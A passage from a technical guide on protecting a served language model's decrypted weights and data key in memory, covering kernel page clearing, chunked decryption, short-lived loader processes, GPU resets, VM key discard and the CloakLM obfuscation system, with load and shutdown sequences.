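| `init_on_free` | Compiling the Linux kernel | 8.4% in elapsed time, 24.4% in kernel time |
| `init_on_free` | hackbench, a test of the kernel's scheduler | 7.6% in kernel time |
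| `init_on_free` and `init_on_alloc` together | darktable | 10.2% |

Responding to the darktable result, Michal Hocko, a kernel developer at SUSE, said that the feature was expected to have overhead and that the numbers roughly matched the original ones. According to the option's help text, the impact is 3% to 5% in most cases.

Both projects timed kernel compilation and got very different results. Their hardware was 14 years apart, but their designs also differed. Chow and colleagues' kernel did not clear pages that held file contents, and where possible it reused uncleared pages for incoming data that would overwrite them anyway. `init_on_free` clears every page as soon as it is freed, which is slower because the old data has often left the processor's cache by then. The related option `init_on_alloc` clears memory when the kernel hands it out, and it did not measurably change the elapsed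 time of the same compilation.

The stricter rule helps the service if a loader puts a decrypted weights file in an in-memory filesystem. Chow and colleagues' kernel would treat the file as ordinary file data and not clear it, while `init_on_free` clears its pages once someone deletes the file and no program still uses it.

These percentages are a poor guide to the service's own delay, though. The most demanding of Chow and colleagues' programs freed 6.4 GB over three and a half minutes, whereas the service might free 420 GB all at once and then almost nothing. Dividing the amount freed by the memory bandwidth therefore gives a better estimate. Part of this wiping replaces later work, because Linux can often skip clearing a page on allocation if it cleared the page when a program released it.

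`init_on_free` doesn't clear memory that a process keeps, such as small freed heap blocks and PyTorch's cache of page-locked memory. Chow and colleagues' modified C library would have cleared the heap blocks but not PyTorch's cache.

The option is off by default in the standard kernel, though its developers expected Android and ChromeOS to turn it on. In May 2025, Cook (2025) proposed in *configs/hardening* that it be added to the kernel's recommended settings for hardened systems, "to reduce stale data lifetimes". Operators can turn it on by adding `init_on_free=1` to the boot options. On a machine dedicated to serving a valuable model, losing a few per cent of processor time is probably acceptable, since the GPUs do most of the computation.

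### Why the data key comes first

The service should wipe the data key before it starts wiping the weights. The key decrypts the whole encrypted file, while a leftover 2.1 GB buffer reveals 1.5% of the model. People also tend to copy encrypted files to backups and shared servers because they consider them safe to store there.

A leaked key is also hard to make harmless. The owner can re-encrypt the weights with a new key, but an attacker who kept a copy of the old file can still decrypt it. Restricting access to the encrypted file helps limit the harm from a leaked key, because the key is useless without the file, but it doesn't protect plaintext in a buffer.

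The service should wipe the key before the 420 GB of plaintext. If it starts with the plaintext and crashes after half a minute, the key is still in memory. Wiping the key takes no noticeable time, and the service can do it as soon as it has decrypted the last piece, even while the GPUs are still receiving data. It must also release the cipher object, which holds the round keys.

### Decrypting in pieces

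In the loader with one page-locked buffer, each new tensor overwrites the one before it, so most of the plaintext disappears without a separate wipe. But a short tensor overwrites only the beginning of a long one. If a 16 KB vector follows the 2.1 GB vocabulary table, nearly the whole table stays in the buffer. The loader must therefore wipe the entire buffer as its last step.

Smaller pieces reduce the amount at risk. At 64 MB each, the file would have 2,188 pieces, and the final wipe would take about six milliseconds at 10 GB/s. The 16-byte tags that detect tampering would add only 35 KB to the file. However, an attacker could swap two pieces, and both tags would still pass verification. To prevent this, the owner should include each piece's position in the data that its tag protects. With AES-GCM, the position can go in the associated data, which is empty in the Python examples.

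A loader can run faster by using two buffers, decrypting into one while the GPU reads from the other. It then has to wait for both transfers to finish before it wipes the two buffers.

Decrypting straight into the final buffer would avoid the staging copy. This is simplest if the model runs on the main processor, or on a machine where the GPU reads the same memory, like those UMLoad is designed for. With a separate GPU, the loader could send the encrypted pieces across and decrypt them there, so main memory would never hold plaintext weights. But the data key and its round keys would then be in GPU memory, which is harder to check, and Di Pietro and colleagues recovered part of an AES key from that kind of program. For the example, a small staging buffer in main memory seems the better choice.

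All these steps depend on the service's own code and the libraries it calls. Developers can test them by searching a memory dump for a known tensor, but most of the methods that follow can't be tested this way.

### Ending a short-lived loader process

Trail of Bits' *Memory zeroization* ranks ending a process as the highest of three levels of wiping. When a worker process that handled a secret exits, the kernel takes back all its memory, including stack copies, old blocks and PyTorch's cache, so nobody has to find the copies first.

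The difficulty with a model is that a process's GPU memory normally disappears with it. The serving process therefore has to allocate the tensors, and the loader only fills them:

```python
import torch.multiprocessing as mp

if __name__ == "__main__":
    model = build_empty_model(device="cuda")
    loader = mp.get_context("spawn").Process(
        target=fetch_key_and_load, args=(model.state_dict(),))
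    loader.start()
    loader.join()
    if loader.exitcode != 0:
        raise SystemExit("loading failed")
    serve(model)
```

PyTorch sends the loader a handle to each GPU tensor instead of a copy. The loader writes the weights through these handles, and the weights remain after the loader exits because the server owns the memory. `fetch_key_and_load` runs only in the loader, so the data key, the session keys and the staging buffer never exist in the server process, which will answer requests for months. A memory-disclosure bug in the server, such as a flaw in its HTTP code, therefore can't leak them.

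Ending a process puts the leftover copies out of reach of most attackers but doesn't by itself erase them. With `init_on_free`, the kernel clears the pages when it releases them. Without it, an administrator, a compromised kernel or a cold-boot attack might still recover the key, so the loader should wipe the key and the buffer before it exits. Trail of Bits also describes a more complex version that overwrites all of a worker's writable memory just before killing it, but says even this gives no guarantee at the hardware level.

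### Resetting GPUs and discarding memory-encryption keys

The weights may still be in GPU memory after the service stops. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024), a report on a shared supercomputer, reports that GPUs don't clear their memory before the next user's job because they can't detect that they have been reassigned. The site's job scheduler therefore runs a script after every job to carry out the vendor's clearing steps. The script runs outside the job, so it doesn't depend on the user's program shutting down properly. The site also assigns each GPU to only one user at a time.

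Anyone relying on a reset to clear memory must trust the vendor's account of what it clears. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that in NVIDIA's confidential mode, the driver also clears large freed allocations in chunks by sending signed commands to a security engine on the GPU.

An operator can destroy 140 GB of data in main memory without overwriting it. Some AMD and Intel server processors can encrypt each virtual machine's memory with a separate key that stays inside the processor. When the operator shuts down the virtual machine, the processor's firmware discards the key, and the memory chips hold only ciphertext that nobody can decrypt. This takes almost no time and covers every copy in the encrypted memory, including copies the operator doesn't know about.

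This method has several gaps:

- It works only when the virtual machine ends. Until then, every program in the machine sees plaintext as usual, so the encryption doesn't stop a memory-disclosure bug.
- The GPU can't read pages encrypted with the virtual machine's key. Data on its way to the GPU has to go through shared pages outside that encryption. In confidential mode, the driver encrypts the data separately, but otherwise those pages hold plaintext weights.
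- It doesn't cover GPU memory.
- The operator can't observe the key's destruction and has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

The methods combine well because they erase different things at different times.

| Method | What it erases | When | Who has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reusable buffer | Each piece, when the next overwrites it | During loading | The service's developers |
| Decrypting into the final buffer | Nothing, but it avoids the staging copy | During loading | The decryption library, which may make temporary copies |
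| Wiping the staging buffer | Whatever is left in the buffer | After the last transfer | The service's developers |
| Ending the loader process | All its main memory | At exit with `init_on_free`, otherwise when the kernel reuses the pages | The kernel's developers |
| Resetting the GPU | GPU memory, if the vendor says so | After the service stops | The GPU vendor |
| Discarding the virtual machine's key | Everything in its encrypted main memory | When the virtual machine ends | The processor vendor |

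### Keeping the key out of the service

Another option is to have a separate process hold the data key and decrypt pieces on request, so that the service never has the key. An SSH agent signs for its client in the same way. This makes sense for a key that a program needs for months. The service needs its data key only while the model loads, and the short-lived loader already keeps the key out of the server during that time. A permanent key process would keep the key in memory for longer, and an attacker who took over the service could use that process to decrypt the file.

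A hardware security module is a separate device that uses keys without revealing them. Sending all 140 GB through one would usually be impractical, since most are built for short messages. Instead, the module commonly holds a master key and uses it only to decrypt the data key, which it then sends to the service. This protects the master key well and lets the owner refuse or record requests. But the data key still ends up in the loader's memory, and the loader has to wipe it.

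Software can offer some of the same protection. The Lixom system of Hornetz and colleagues keeps keys in executable code that can't be read as data. To reuse that memory, a program has to request that the hypervisor unlock it, and the hypervisor clears each page first. The kernel component makes the same request for all remaining pages when a program exits or crashes, so the key is cleared even if the program crashes before wiping it. The pages also can't be swapped to disk. AES ran at full speed, and in some tests Lixom was up to 6% faster than OpenSSL.

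The strong version requires a modified Xen hypervisor and Intel processors. A lighter version needs no hypervisor and also runs on AMD processors. It is meant to stop only attackers who exploit flaws such as Meltdown, because any code running in the program can switch the protection off. For a key that exists for a few minutes, neither version seems worth the trouble unless the operator distrusts the virtual machine's kernel. The service's long-lived credential would benefit more from this protection.

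### CloakLM and weights in use

Wiping cannot protect the weights while the model answers requests, because the GPUs read them for every piece of text they produce. Even confidential mode leaves the weights in plaintext, since decrypting them on every access would be too slow. Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which confidential mode added about 10% to 20% to response times, and they estimate that most models run without it.

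Their system, CloakLM, is designed for this period. It assumes that the service's own machine, including its operating system and drivers, is trustworthy, and that the attacker sees raw bytes from outside it. The attacker might tap the link between the processor and the GPU, read GPU memory from another host, or control a different GPU on the same network. Such an attacker gets the numbers without the records that show which tensor is where. Normally this hardly matters, because the regular layout of the weights gives the order away. CloakLM disturbs that layout in three ways:

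1. It sends the layers to the GPU in random order.
2. It scatters each tensor over GPU memory in pages of 2 MB, and can reshuffle the pages later. The program's own addresses don't change, so the model runs as before.
3. It fills idle time on the link with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, CloakLM reduced the share of address ranges backed by neighboring physical pages from 91% to 2%. The researchers then attacked their own system by dumping GPU memory and trying different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model without CloakLM but could not rebuild even 64 MB with it. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

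The CloakLM paper also reports an emulated attack on the link, using a small image-style network that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker's reconstructed copy had an accuracy of about 0.9 without CloakLM and about 0.5 with shuffled layers, which is no better than guessing.

Shuffling pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and didn't measurably slow responses when done only about once every 1,500 steps. The extra traffic delayed startup more, by 9.1 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. At that rate, the example's 70 billion parameters would take roughly 80 seconds longer to load, a longer delay than any of the wipes above.

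The results depend on the attacker's method. Every 2 MB page still contains a million correct parameters in plaintext, and trying different page orders is a crude way to reassemble the model. If the secret model is a further-trained version of a public one, an attacker might instead match each page to the most similar part of the public model, which the reported attacks did not include. Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may find ways around the system. They also treat leftover data in memory as a separate problem, so a service that uses CloakLM still has to clear its GPUs' memory at shutdown.

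### A loading and shutdown sequence for the example

Before the first start, the operator turns on `init_on_free` and turns off swapping, hibernation and crash dumps. The owner encrypts the weights in numbered pieces. Loading then goes like this:

1. The server process starts and creates empty tensors on the GPUs. It has neither the data key nor the credential for the key server.
2. The server starts the loader and passes it handles to the tensors.
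3. The loader connects to the key server, receives the 32 raw bytes in a buffer of its own, and sets up the cipher.
4. For each piece, the loader decrypts into the staging buffer, checks the tag, copies the data to a GPU and waits for the transfer to finish. If a tag is wrong, it stops.
5. After the last piece, the loader overwrites the data key, deletes the cipher object so that OpenSSL wipes the round keys, and closes the connection to the key server.
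6. The loader wipes the whole staging buffer.
7. The loader exits. The kernel clears its remaining memory, including any copies that steps 5 and 6 missed.
8. The credential expires, and the server starts to accept requests.

The loader should run steps 5 and 6 in a `finally` block so they run even if step 4 fails. If the loader crashes, step 7 still removes what it left behind.

From step 8 on, the weights exist in plaintext only on the GPUs, apart from any copies in the driver's buffers. The server can clear each user's attention cache as it runs, which added less than 0.6% overhead in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests. An operator worried about attackers outside the machine can also use CloakLM or confidential mode during this period.

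A planned shutdown takes the steps in this order:

1. The server stops accepting requests and waits for the GPUs to finish.
2. It overwrites the full storage of every tensor, the attention cache and any other buffers it still holds. If eight GPUs share the weights equally, each has 17.5 GB of them, which takes about five milliseconds at 3.35 TB/s.
3. It waits for the GPUs again, because PyTorch returns before the zeros have reached memory, and then exits.
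4. A script that doesn't belong to the service resets the GPUs by the vendor's documented procedure. This covers older copies in PyTorch's cache.
5. If the machine is a virtual one with encrypted memory, the operator shuts it down, and the processor discards the key.

The first three steps don't happen after a crash, so the operator should set the script to run however the service ends. The operator also shouldn't release the machine to another customer until the reset has succeeded. If a GPU has failed so badly that it can't be reset, the weights may still be in its memory, so the operator should cut its power before anyone else gets access to it.
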